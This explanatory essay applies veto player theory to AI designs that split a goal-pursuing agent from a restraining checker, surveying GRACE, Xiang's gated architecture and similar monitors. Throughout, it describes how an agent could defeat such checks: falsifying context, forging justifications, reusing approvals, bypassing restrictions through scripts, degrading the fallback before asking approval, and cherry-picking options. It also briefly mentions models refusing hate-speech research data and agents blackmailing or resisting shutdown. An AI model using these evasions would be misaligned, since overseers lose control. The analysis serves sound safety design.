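# Separating goal pursuit from restraint in AI systems: lessons from veto player theory

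## One part pursues the goal, another can refuse

An AI system that acts in the world, by sending messages, running code or moving money, must find actions that serve its goal and avoid those that would do harm. Many systems use a single trained model for both jobs, but some designs for safe AI divide them between components. The *goal-pursuing part* searches for actions that achieve a goal and proposes them. The *restraining part* can refuse a proposed action but does not pursue the goal itself. After a refusal, the *status quo*, or fallback, takes effect: the system does nothing, asks a person, or keeps running as it was.

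Political scientists call an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo a *veto player*. Veto player theory, which George Tsebelis developed to compare political systems, examines how such actors affect the chances of change. A restraining part is a veto player in this sense. Computer security has its own version of the idea. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a scheme for verifying what AI agents do, assigns planning, authorizing, executing and recording to different components, and traces the concern for separating them to work by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder in 1975. Without the separation, the planner quietly becomes the executor as well and certifies its own records.

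The division now appears in both theory and products. The Scientist AI proposal describes a model without goals that estimates the risk of another system's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks a coding agent's actions before they run.

### Putting a price on harm

A designer could try to do without a veto by giving the system a single objective, with a penalty for harm, and letting it pick the plan with the highest total. Suppose the system has three plans to choose from, and each unit of harm lowers a plan's total by 20.

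| Plan | Gain | Harm score | Gain minus 20 per unit of harm | Under a veto above harm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | allowed |
| 2 | 60 | 2 | 20 | allowed |
| 3 | 500 | 9 | 320 | refused |

With the penalty, the system picks the third plan because a gain of 500 easily outweighs nine units of harm. A veto on anything above harm 3 rules out that plan, so the system picks the second.

Raising the penalty above 20 per unit of harm would not make the system choose the second plan, because no penalty does. The second plan beats the first only if the penalty is below 27.5, and it beats the third only if the penalty is above about 62.9. The third plan wins at any penalty below 55, and the first wins at any penalty above that. A higher penalty also gives only temporary protection. At 60 per unit, the third plan scores −40 and loses, but a variant with the same harm and a gain of 600 would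 score 60 and win. Whatever the penalty, a harmful plan with a large enough gain can still win, and a system that gets better at searching will find more such plans while the penalty stays where the designer set it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general argument about training neural networks. Their smallest example asks for the *x* between 0 and π/2 that minimizes cos *x* while keeping sin *x* at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The answer is *x* = arcsin ε, right at the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimizing cos *x* + *c* sin *x* instead. For any *c* below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For any *c* above 1, it is at 0, which is needlessly cautious. When *c* is exactly 1, the two ends tie, and both still give a lower value than arcsin ε. In convex problems, where the trade-off curve has no dents, a correct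 penalty weight does exist, though someone has to know it, but deep learning problems are rarely convex.

Ramirez and colleagues' second complaint about penalties concerns accountability. Anyone can check a model against a stated limit, and relaxing the limit is a visible change. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They still accept penalties for soft preferences.

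A veto is also crude. It blocks a plan with harm 3.1 however large the gain, and it treats harm 0 and harm 2 alike. It leads to the second plan only if the goal-pursuing part proposes that plan after a refusal. If that part gets only one attempt and proposes the third plan, the outcome is the status quo.

Both rules depend on accurate harm scores. If the system misreads the third plan's harm as 2, the plan scores 460 under the penalty and passes the veto, so both rules pick it.

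So the three plans support a hard limit, but not yet a second component, since a single program could apply the limit to its own plans. The reason for a second component is that the harm scores can be wrong. A search for high gain across many plans tends to find the ones whose harm has been underestimated, because a dangerous, high-gain plan gets past the limit only when its harm is scored too low. If one component does both the searching and the scoring, nothing catches its mistakes before it acts, but a second component can help to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

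### GRACE: a moral module, a decision-making module and a guard

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) argues against AI agents that combine usefulness and morality in one opaque decision rule, and proposes using three modules that act in sequence instead.

The moral module first reads the current observation, applies default rules with priorities among them, and outputs the types of action that the system may take, such as "protect this data" or "report this risk". The decision-making module, which wraps the original AI agent, receives that list along with the observation and proposes a concrete action, such as calling a particular telephone number. Finally, the guard receives the proposed action, the permitted types and the observation, and blocks any action that fits none of the permitted types. It may then suggest an alternative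 or send the decision-making module back to try again. Restraint is therefore split between the moral module, which sets the limits for each situation, and the guard, which applies them. A moral advisor outside the system, who might be a user or a committee of experts, corrects the rules case by case.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary therapy assistant and point to two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and one with language models. They report no measurements of how well the design works.

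In the illustration's failure case, the assistant starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location counts as private data, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it. In the longer version of the paper, *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), the decision-making module then chooses to do nothing, and the guard confirms that this discloses no data. Every module has worked to specification, but nobody has called for help. Inaction, which designers often treat as the safe fallback, is harmful here. The moral advisor only afterwards adds a higher-priority rule about reporting foreseeable harm.

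In a harder variant, the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule about the patient's wishes then conflicts with the rule about reporting, and neither has priority. The moral module passes both options to the decision-making module, which chooses partly by what serves its own objective. The restraining part therefore leaves the hardest question in the example to the goal-pursuing part.

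### Xiang's separation of intent, authorization and execution

GRACE mostly treats the agent as something to guide, while Xiang (2026), in *Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture*, treats it as a possible adversary. The April 2026 design has three layers, the first of which, the policy layer, contains the language model that does the planning. This layer turns the user's request into a structured intent consisting of a declared task type, the actions needed and a short chain of justification. The design treats all of this layer's output as untrusted.

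The authorization layer then runs the intent through a series of gates and rejects it if it fails any of them. The first gate looks up the declared task in a table and checks that the requested capabilities do not exceed the minimum for such a task. The next uses a separate similarity model to compare the intent with the user's original words, and rejects intents that have drifted too far. Later gates can require human approval, check formal constraints and apply a list of absolute prohibitions, including one on attempts to resist shutdown. If an intent passes, the layer issues a signed, single-use token that expires after 30 to 300 seconds. The execution layer does only what a valid token permits. A last filter checks outgoing text for coercion, since a model can blackmail someone using only its ordinary permission to send email.

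The restraining part receives the structured intent, the original request and the outgoing text. The policy layer gets only status codes back and cannot read the audit log, because a model that could study its refusals might learn where the boundary runs. GRACE instead allows the moral module to share its reasons, so that the agent can learn why an action is off limits. Both choices are defensible, and which is right depends on whether the goal-pursuing part would use the explanation to comply with the rule or to get around it.

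Xiang built a prototype and attacked it in a mock environment. None of 10,000 adversarial inputs, such as forged instructions and replayed tokens, caused an unauthorized action. Another 5,000 tasks tried to steer the model toward a different goal disguised as a similar-sounding one, such as data theft presented as summarization. These attacks succeeded 41.2% of the time without the drift check and 3.9% with it. Removing the absolute prohibitions raised attack success across the whole corpus from 3.9% to 34.8%, the largest effect of any single mechanism.

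The first result mainly shows that the mechanism works, in that actions without a token do not run. The second bears more directly on safety but has two weaknesses. First, Xiang ran the tests with a similarity threshold of 0.82, whereas the design's default is 0.40, which would let more drifted intents through. Second, the theorem meant to guarantee the system's fidelity to the user's goal assumes that the policy model does not pursue another goal while constructing a false justification good enough to pass the similarity check. This comes close to assuming away the case one worries about. Xiang acknowledges this and calls a violation of the assumption the formal boundary of the defence. In the tests, 6.9% of the constructed justifications got past the combined checks.

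*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) documents two ways a similar gate failed in practice. The first implementation verified a digest of the stated intent, so an agent could get approval for one action and then run a different one. The fix was to have the gate judge the exact bytes about to execute. A later version let an agent reuse an old approval and blocked only 77.8% of attempts. It blocked all of them once approvals became single-use.

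### Chang's three branches

*A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (Chang, 2025) makes the political analogy most explicit. A language model serves as the executive and writes text. A module called DIKE serves as the legislature and sets ethical guardrails. ERIS serves as the judiciary and contests DIKE's rulings from the standpoint of different cultures and contexts.

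DIKE reads a finished text, estimates the emotions in it, and places it on a scale of linguistic behaviour that runs, for letters, from despair to joy. If the text falls outside the range an administrator has marked as acceptable, DIKE suggests a revision and ERIS argues against it. Their debate starts at a "contentiousness" of 90%, which falls each round until it is below 10%. If the two agree, the system rewrites the text, and if they reach an impasse, the question goes to human moderators. DIKE's power to edit is larger than a veto, and ERIS is there to keep DIKE from censoring too much, so neither simply refuses.

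The tests cover much less than the framework proposes. According to the preprint, *A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (2025), Chang had planned to use hate speech, but GPT-4 and Gemini refused to process it, so the experiments used love letters. On 24 test letters, DIKE classified the writer's linguistic behaviour 11.3 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4 did without special preparation, a difference of two or three letters. The experiment shows that a separate module can sort letters by emotional tone, but it does not measure how often the three branches together stop harmful text, or how often ERIS stops DIKE from rejecting harmless text.

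### Four senses of "independent"

All of these designs keep the restraining part separate, and Chang explicitly calls the three branches independent. "Independent" can mean at least four things, and a system may be independent in one sense but not in the others.

*Separate weights* means that the two parts are models with different learned parameters. Xiang requires this of the language model that plans and the one that checks outgoing text. Two copies of one model with different instructions do not meet this requirement.

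*Separate training* means that the parts learned from different data or by different methods. Chang's framework shows how easily a system can fall short of this. GPT-4 rewrote the letters DIKE learned from and identified the emotions in them. It also supplied part of the answer key for the test, along with Gemini and five students. DIKE may be a distinct module, but it inherits GPT-4's classification of which language expresses despair.

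*Separate information* means the restraining part has information that did not come from the goal-pursuing part. In GRACE's therapy example, all three modules work from the same patient message, so a misleading message would mislead all three.

*Separate interests* means that the restraining part gains nothing when a proposal goes through. A person's interests include pay and career, while a trained model's depend on what its training rewarded. A reviewer model that was rewarded whenever the joint task succeeded would have an incentive to approve proposals.

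If two checkers each miss one harmful action in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful action in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same actions, the second checker adds nothing, and one in ten still gets through. Separate weights and separate training can help make the checkers' mistakes unrelated, though neither guarantees it.

A restraining part that lacks accurate information can fail even if it is perfect in every other respect. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes this problem in AAM/5C, a blueprint for corporate computer systems in which AI agents act on their own. One layer proposes an action, a second decides by fixed written policy, a third issues a token, and a checkpoint verifies the token before anything runs. The deciding layer contains no language model, so identical inputs always produce identical verdicts, and argument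 cannot change them. But Goujon observes that an agent that falsifies the context it passes along obtains "a deterministic and false verdict".

In one of Goujon's examples, an agent proposes to reroute network traffic to raise sales, and the deciding layer refuses because policy forbids rerouting during a software deployment. If the deciding layer learned about deployments only from that agent, the agent could falsely report that none was in progress, and the policy engine would apply its rule correctly and approve. The third plan has the same problem when its harm of 9 is entered as 2. To prevent this, Goujon requires that components other than the agent under evaluation attest the facts that decide the case, or that the deciding layer collect them itself. This still relies on trusted components, since a compromised one could distort the verdict in the same way. Goujon's blueprint is conceptual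 and includes no measurements, but the condition on inputs follows logically and applies equally to GRACE's guard and Xiang's gates.

### Two error rates and four failures

Two rates measure how well a restraining part sorts harmful actions from harmless ones. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions it lets through (false negatives), and the *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions it refuses (false positives). Xiang's drift check had a miss rate of 6.3% and a false-block rate of 4.8%. Goujon's targets for AAM/5C amount to a miss rate below 1% and a false-block rate below 0.5%.

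Neither rate means much alone, because a component can achieve a miss rate of zero by refusing everything, or avoid blocking harmless actions by approving everything. The practical effect of the two rates also depends on how rare harm is. Suppose that Xiang's rates carried over to a system in which one action in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, about 6 of the 100 harmful ones would get through, and the system would refuse about 4,800 harmless ones. About 98% of all refusals would be mistakes, which would soon give the people who handle them reason to approve actions without checking them carefully. A stricter threshold could catch more harmful actions, but Xiang notes that it also rejects more legitimate tasks that take several steps, because the later steps look less and less like the original request.

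Error rates describe single verdicts under test conditions, but a divided system can also fail through the relations between its parts, in four ways. *Gridlock* occurs when no change is possible because someone refuses every alternative to the status quo. *Collusion* occurs when the two parts act together against the interest of those the restraint should protect. *Capture* occurs when the restraining part comes to serve those it should restrain, because of how it is paid, appointed, trained or informed. *Overreach* occurs when the restraining part blocks harmless actions or uses its power to steer outcomes beyond its remit.

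## What veto player theory predicts

Political scientists used to compare governments one feature at a time: presidential or parliamentary, one legislative chamber or two, two parties or many. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, instead compared all systems by whose agreement a change of policy requires. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, contrasts Greece, where a new law needs only a vote of parliament, with the United States, where it needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds majorities override the president.

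Some veto players get their position from a constitution, while others, such as the parties in a coalition, have it because the government cannot carry on without them. The theory's main prediction concerns *policy stability*, meaning the difficulty of moving far from the status quo. Tsebelis does not count stability as good or bad, since that depends on whether the status quo is worth keeping. In the 1995 article, Tsebelis remarks that "default solution" would be a more appropriate term than "status quo", because a refusal sometimes leads to something worse than the present situation.

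### An example on a line

The theory places every possible outcome at a point in a space and gives each veto player an ideal point there. Players prefer outcomes closer to their ideal points. A single line is enough for most of what follows. Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's servers and the line measures the condition of the system, where 0 is its condition today, 10 is a complete rebuild, and negative numbers are states of damage. The goal-pursuing part's ideal point is 10, and the restraining part's is 2, a small and well-tested repair.

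If the status quo is 0, it lies two units from the restraining part's ideal point, so that part accepts any outcome within two units of that point, from 0 to 4. (By the usual convention, an indifferent player accepts.) The goal-pursuing part accepts anything from 0 to 20. The overlap, from 0 to 4, is the *winset*, the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo.

Which of the possible outcomes in the winset occurs depends on the *agenda setter*, the actor who chooses which proposal the others must accept or refuse. If the goal-pursuing part makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it picks 4. The restraining part then ends up two units from its ideal point, the same distance as at 0, so only the goal-pursuing part gains. If the restraining part makes the proposal instead, it picks 2.

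With a status quo of 5, no change passes. The restraining part accepts only −1 to 5 and the goal-pursuing part accepts only 5 to 15, so the two ranges overlap only at the status quo. The same happens from any starting point between 2 and 10, because every move takes the system further from one part's ideal. That interval is the *core*, the set of outcomes that the veto players cannot agree to change once they are in place, and gridlock in this theory means that the status quo lies inside it.

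| Status quo | Restraining parts at | Who proposes | The others accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | goal-pursuing part | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| −6 | 2 | goal-pursuing part | −6 to 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | goal-pursuing part | −1 to 5 | 5 (no change) |
| 0 | 2 and 3 | goal-pursuing part | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | goal-pursuing part | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | restraining part | 0 to 20 | 2 |

In two dimensions, the core of three separate veto players is the triangle formed by their ideal points. A body that decides by majority usually has no core in two or more dimensions, because some majority nearly always prefers another point. Tsebelis therefore works mainly with the winset.

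### Number, distance and cohesion

Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, because the new player can only reject outcomes the others would have accepted. Moving one veto player further from another along the same line never enlarges it either. At the extreme, a legislature can become unable to pass laws, as Poland's often was when any single deputy could block them.

A committee that decides by majority counts as one veto player. The more its members' preferences differ (the lower its internal cohesion), the more changes it may accept, because different majorities can form behind different proposals. Tsebelis sets a limit on these changes using the *yolk*, the smallest circle that intersects every median line (a line with a majority of members on each side, counting those on the line itself). If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre is at distance *d* from the status quo, everything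 the committee could accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. An individual's yolk has radius zero, so an individual accepts nothing farther than *d* from its centre.

Tsebelis uses Europe as an example. Until the mid-1980s, every member government could in practice block European legislation in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, which turned many individual veto players into a single collective one. Within five years, hundreds of new laws had completed the single market.

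The same distinction applies to panels of reviewing models. Three reviewers that must all approve an action are three veto players, while three that decide by majority vote are a single veto player that blocks fewer actions. The voting rule can also become stricter unintentionally. If approval requires an absolute majority of all members, an absence counts as a refusal. With a quarter of the members absent, two-thirds of those present must agree, and with half absent, all of them must. This would happen on a panel of models whenever some of them failed to answer in time.

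Majority voting has a further weakness if the proposer can keep trying. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a sequence of proposals, adapting each one to what earlier votes have left in place. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many settings with several dimensions, the setter gets its favourite outcome from any starting point, even though the voters see what is coming. An individual veto does not have this weakness. Once the restraining part on the line has accepted 4, it will never accept 5. A designer who reduces gridlock by replacing individual vetoes with a vote may therefore give up more protection than the voting threshold suggests.

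A veto also has to be hard to override or bypass. *Veto Games*, a set of notes on simple models of legislatures, points out that a veto that a simple majority can override is the same as no veto. When President Mitterrand of France refused to sign the government's ordinances in the 1980s, the right-wing majority bypassed him by passing the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. An agent that cannot delete a file but can run a script that deletes it can bypass its restriction in a similar way.

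### When another reviewer adds nothing

In the table, a second restraining part at 3 changes nothing, because it would accept anything from 0 to 6 and the part at 2 has already ruled out everything above 4. This is an instance of Tsebelis's *absorption rule*, under which a new veto player whose ideal point lies among those of the existing players has no effect on the winset.

The proof works in any number of dimensions. Suppose all the existing players prefer some proposal to the status quo, but the newcomer prefers the status quo. A boundary halfway between the two outcomes, at right angles to the line joining them, separates the players closer to the proposal from those closer to the status quo. All the existing players must then be on one side and the newcomer on the other, which is impossible if the newcomer's ideal point lies among theirs.

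A French president is absorbed in this way when their party holds the parliamentary majority, but not when the opposing party does, although the president's constitutional powers are the same in both cases. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) concludes that just counting veto players can mislead, since many of them may be redundant.

A second restraining part at 1 does change the outcome. It accepts only 0 to 2, so the goal-pursuing part can get only 2 instead of 4. The drawback is that the core now runs from 1 to 10, so a system at 1.5 can no longer move up a little, as it could before.

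An extra reviewer restrains the agent only if it is stricter, on the matter at hand, than the strictest reviewer already there. Suppose a new reviewer sits at 12, beyond even the goal-pursuing part at 10. The absorption rule does not apply, since 12 is outside the range from 2 to 10, yet from a status quo of 0 the result is still 4. The new reviewer could even block a correction. If the system somehow reached 11, both original parts would want to bring it back to 10, and the new reviewer would refuse.

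### A bad fallback weakens the veto

The second row of the table is the most worrying for safety. With a status quo of −6, the restraining part is eight units from its ideal point, so it accepts anything up to 10, and the goal-pursuing part gets its ideal outcome. For any status quo between −6 and 2, the result is 4 minus the status quo, so lowering the status quo by one unit moves the result one unit closer to the goal-pursuing part's ideal point.

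Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out this logic for public budgets. Their agenda setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that will pass. The official proposes a single figure to voters, and if a majority rejects it, spending reverts to a fallback level set by law. If the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it often raises the budget that passes and never reduces it.

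One of their illustrations is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will pay for a new one, and the department asks for the most they will accept. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. But if the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a project that every voter would prefer to be smaller.

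Oregon school districts could levy an amount without a vote based on what they had spent in 1916, increased by 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a low 1916 base would now spend more, because their voters faced a worse alternative. They also warned that "zero-base budgeting", a reform meant to make agencies justify all their spending from zero, could strengthen the agencies. Few legislators would let an important service lose all its funding, so an agency that controlled the proposal could ask for a great deal.

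A restraining part can respond to a bad fallback in two ways, and neither works well. If it compares each proposal with the fallback, it accepts a harmful plan when the fallback is worse, as in the second row. If it applies a fixed limit, like the veto on plans with harm above 3, it blocks the plan and the bad fallback takes effect. GRACE's therapy assistant failed in the second way, by keeping the patient's location private. Because a veto leaves the fallback in place, it makes a system safe only to the extent that the fallback is safe.

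Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the fallback, so the setter can't change it. An agent that works in many small steps may be able to. Suppose the agent takes the old database offline, a routine step that needs no approval, and then asks permission for the complete rebuild. Refusal now means an outage. On the line, the agent has shifted the status quo from 0 to −6 and raised its result from 4 to 10, without lying. A restraining part that reviews only the dramatic actions would miss this, so it also needs to review the steps that make a later refusal more harmful.

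Proposing power does not have this weakness. If the restraining part makes the proposal, it gets 2 whether the status quo is 0 or −6, because the goal-pursuing part prefers 2 to either. Tsebelis finds the contrast between vetoing and governing in Livy's history of Rome, where the tribunes wear out their power through their own veto while the other party holds the executive. DIKE, in Chang's framework, suggests revisions, and GRACE's guard can suggest alternatives, so both already have some power to propose. But to propose, the restraining part must be able to find good plans, which is the goal-pursuing part's speciality. The restraining part would also choose the outcome rather than only refuse proposals, so if its ideal point is wrong, there is less to stop it from overreaching.

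Both effects shrink as the winset shrinks. If the restraining parts have ideal points at 1 and 2 and the status quo is 0, the goal-pursuing part would propose 2 and the strictest reviewer would propose 1, so it matters less who proposes. If the status quo is in the core, it doesn't matter who proposes, because no change can pass.

### Choosing the options is a form of power

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, make a related argument about AI agents in regulated industries. The two researchers, who work at the bank Grupo Santander, define *selection power* as the capacity to shape which options exist, which of them a decision-maker sees, and how they are described. A veto further down the line leaves this power in place. In the first row of the table, 2 and 3 are both available and the restraining part prefers either to 4, but it never gets to consider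 them.

They call the resulting failure *cosmetic alignment*. Every option the agent presents passes every rule, and the logs and explanations are in order, but the outcomes still drift from what the institution intended because the agent has left out the alternatives it liked less.

The proposed remedy is to take the selection away from the agent. A fixed program generates a deliberately broad list of candidates. The agent may score the candidates and argue about them, but it cannot add or remove any. A second fixed program discards candidates that break hard rules, evens out extreme scores, and drops any candidate that another beats on every measure. It keeps some variety among the rest, then draws the final selection by a weighted lottery. The system commits to the lottery's random numbers before scoring starts and reveals them only afterwards, so the agent cannot tailor its scores to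 the draw. A last gate requires arguments for and against each option and shuffles their order.

The tests used 15 tasks in three financial settings, with an agent that tried to favour certain candidates. With all the safeguards on, 45.3% of the attacks biased the presented options without triggering a block. Exaggerating scores worked 83.3% of the time across all configurations, and placing every score just above the cut-off worked 74.8%. Attempts to manipulate the order never worked. Two very strict settings reduced successful attacks to zero, but only through gridlock, because they blocked every run.

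de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that the design limits selection power, since the agent could not force a particular outcome with certainty. That seems generous. Their index of how strongly the selection favoured one candidate, which would be zero without favouritism, stood at 0.81 with everything switched on. All the configurations they compared are variants of their own design, so the experiment does not show how much worse an ordinary agent that picks its own options would do. The candidate pool was also small, with few runs per configuration. The conceptual point holds up better than the remedy, and even a perfect version of the remedy would relocate the power: whoever writes the candidate generator becomes the agenda setter.

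An option that takes less effort is to have the goal-pursuing part submit several plans. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that, under some conditions, a proposer does best by offering the veto player a range to choose from. On the line, the veto player would choose 2 from a menu of 2, 3 and 4, but 4 from a menu of 4, 5 and 6. Requiring several plans therefore helps little unless someone else checks how broad the menu is.

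### Freedom for whoever interprets the rules

A wide core also benefits actors who are not veto players, such as the courts and agencies that interpret laws. The legislature can override an interpretation by passing a new law, but only if the veto players agree. Tsebelis points out that a court can therefore choose any reading inside the core without fear that the legislature will reverse it.

Suppose that the law stands at 5 and two veto players stand at 2 and 10, so the core runs from 2 to 10. If a judge reads the law as 9, the player at 2 will be upset, but the player at 10 will not help to restore 5. If the judge reads it as 14, both players prefer 10 and can agree to legislate. Adding a veto player at 1 widens the judge's range to 1 through 10, so more checks on the legislature leave the court with more discretion.

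Tsebelis explains two cases in this way. The US Supreme Court, rather than Congress, took the lead on school desegregation and reproductive rights. The European Court of Justice pushed integration forward while European legislation needed unanimity, and its role declined after qualified majority voting made it easier for governments to act. These are interpretations, and other explanations are possible. Cooter and Ginsburg tested the theory more systematically in 1996. They classified countries by whether courts alone, courts together with the legislature, or the legislature alone had introduced strict liability for injuries from consumer products. *Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* calls this measure of judicial discretion brilliant but limited, and reports that the results fitted the theory.

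In an AI system, the interpreter is whichever component decides what a written limit covers. Suppose a company's policy forbids agents to share confidential data, and a classifier decides what counts as confidential. If changing the classifier requires the agreement of the product team, the safety team and the lawyers, its current reading survives as long as any one of them prefers it to each proposed correction. This matters even if the classifier has no goals of its own. If retraining accidentally shifted its reading from 5 to 3, the shift would last, because whoever prefers 3 could block the repair. Overreach can therefore arise without anyone having approved it. If a single person can correct the classifier, the core shrinks to a point and the problem disappears, but so does the protection that the other two vetoes gave.

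Legislators can anticipate the problem and write more detailed laws. Some scholars of bureaucracy argue that American politicians do this, and that agencies under a single ruling party, as in Britain, are therefore freer. Tsebelis replies that a single veto player does not need detailed laws because it can instruct the agency directly, while several veto players will want to bind the agency but may not agree on how. Goujon's fixed written policy for AI agents is the equivalent of a detailed law. It leaves the deciding layer no room for interpretation if its writers can agree on precise terms.

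### Reviewers that get the facts wrong

How much of this applies to AI systems depends on how they fail. Veto player theory assumes that players have fixed ideal points and know where each proposal lies. The agenda-setter model also assumes that the proposer knows exactly what the others will accept. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. In veto player theory, Tsebelis also excludes deals in which a player accepts a bad proposal in return for something else, because they would make almost any outcome possible.

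A reviewing model typically fails by misjudging what an action will do, which reverses the advice about adding reviewers. Suppose the status quo is 0 and the agent proposes an action that would lead to 9. The restraining part at 2 misreads it as 4 and accepts. A second restraining part at 3, which is redundant under the absorption rule, reads the action correctly and refuses because 9 is well above its limit of 6. The absorption rule identifies reviewers that add nothing when every reviewer sees the facts clearly. When they don't, a more lenient reviewer with independent information can be more useful than a stricter one that makes the same mistakes as the existing reviewer.

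The assumption that preferences are fixed is also doubtful. Designers partly set a reviewing model's ideal point by choosing its instructions, and an agent that can write persuasive text may be able to shift it. The proposer may also control the evidence. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) analyses a proposer who can choose what kind of test to run before the veto player decides. If the two are likely enough to disagree, the proposer does best with a test that reveals part of the truth, and this increases its power over the outcome. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be choosing which checks to run on its own code before submitting it for review.

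*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) shows that when proposals are repeated and the proposer does not know the veto player's limit, the veto player has a reason to turn down offers it would like, in the hope of better ones. On the line, a restraining part might refuse 4 to be offered 3. This gives some support to Xiang's decision to hide the reasons for refusals from the planning model. But a classifier that judges each action on its own merits never refuses strategically, so an agent could find its limit by trying enough actions.

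The model in *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) is probably the closest match to an AI reviewer. A proposer sees several possible policies and puts one forward. The responder can only sometimes evaluate the proposal, and the proposer does not know whether it can. In the paper's main example, each policy gives the proposer *x* and the responder 2 − *x*, where *x* is drawn at random with an average of 1. A policy picked at random would benefit both sides about 86% of the time. But if the proposer always picked the best of four or more policies for itself, the responder would be worse off on average than under the status quo.

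With eight policies and a 25% chance that the responder can evaluate the proposal, the proposer offers a policy that is good for both sides about 84% of the time, but the responder approves only 34% of proposals. When the responder cannot evaluate a proposal, it approves just 17% of the time, because accepting more often would tempt the proposer to make more bad proposals. Both sides would do better with a policy drawn at random from the eight. The proposer's average gain would rise from 0.58 to 0.90, and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03.

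This gridlock arises without any hostility between the parts, because one part searches and the other cannot fully check the results. It can get worse as the search widens. The model assumes a responder that considers why it is seeing this proposal and not another. A classifier that judges each action without considering this is more likely to let cherry-picked actions through than to cause gridlock.

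A better-informed reviewer is the obvious remedy, and in the model it helps both sides. Ali and colleagues' formula implies that if the responder could evaluate half of the proposals instead of a quarter, approvals would rise from 34% to about 67%. The proposer would behave no better than before, but the responder would trust more of what it could not evaluate. The false-block rate would fall from about 62% to 25%, while the miss rate would double, from about 13% to 26%. Further information starts to lower the miss rate only once the responder can evaluate roughly two proposals in three. The responder tolerates the higher miss rate because it weighs gains and losses equally. If the losses were catastrophic, it would have reason to refuse everything it could not evaluate.

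## Bargains between parts that each hold a veto

Veto player theory leaves out deals between the players, but an AI system has more opportunities for them than most parliaments do, because its two parts may interact thousands of times a day. The restraining part could allow one harmful action in exchange for the goal-pursuing part giving up several others. If both parts preferred the deal to no deal, the system would still have two vetoes but would act as though it had one goal.

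### A committee that must agree on everything

Decision theorists usually describe an agent by a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the agent always picks the outcome with the higher number. One defence of this description is that agents that don't fit it can be exploited. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a person will pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up paying for the option they started with.

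Wentworth (2019) points out in *Why Subagents?* that a committee that requires unanimity also has no utility function, yet nobody can exploit it in this way. In the example, a committee of two orders a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, with or without mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms, with or without pepperoni. Both will accept a change from a plain pizza to one with either topping. But the first member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second vetoes the reverse.

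The committee's preferences are *incomplete*, which means that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent committee would switch pizzas to get a free drink, but this one keeps whichever pizza it has.

A system whose two members each hold a veto cannot be exploited, because it accepts only swaps that leave neither member worse off. If a series of swaps returned it to its original pizza with a dollar less, both members would be worse off than at the start. That is impossible, because no single swap made either of them worse off.

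*Why Subagents?* shows that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The committee accepts a move only if it lowers no member's utility. Each member's utility is one dimension, and the smallest number of members needed is called the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

A committee whose members each hold a veto tends to keep its current choice, so what it chooses depends on its history. Suppose one member prefers pepperoni pizza, another prefers mushroom, and nobody sells a pizza with both toppings. Both pizzas are then in what veto player theory calls the core, meaning that the committee would keep either one if it already had it. Financial markets behave similarly. Traders accept only trades that suit them and never decide together to redistribute their wealth, so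 two markets with the same prices may behave differently because different traders have become rich.

This stability keeps anyone from pumping money out of the committee, but it can also make the committee turn down free money. Suppose someone offers to swap the committee's pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza plus a dollar, and then to swap the mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one plus another dollar. Accepting both offers would leave the committee with a pepperoni pizza and two dollars. But the pepperoni member will veto the first swap if it cares more about the topping than about a dollar and considers only the offer at hand.

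### How the members can trade vetoes

Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the members of such a committee usually have reason to sign a contract that makes the committee's preferences complete. Wentworth's *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023) gives a short version of the argument, and a few numbers for the pizza committee can illustrate it.

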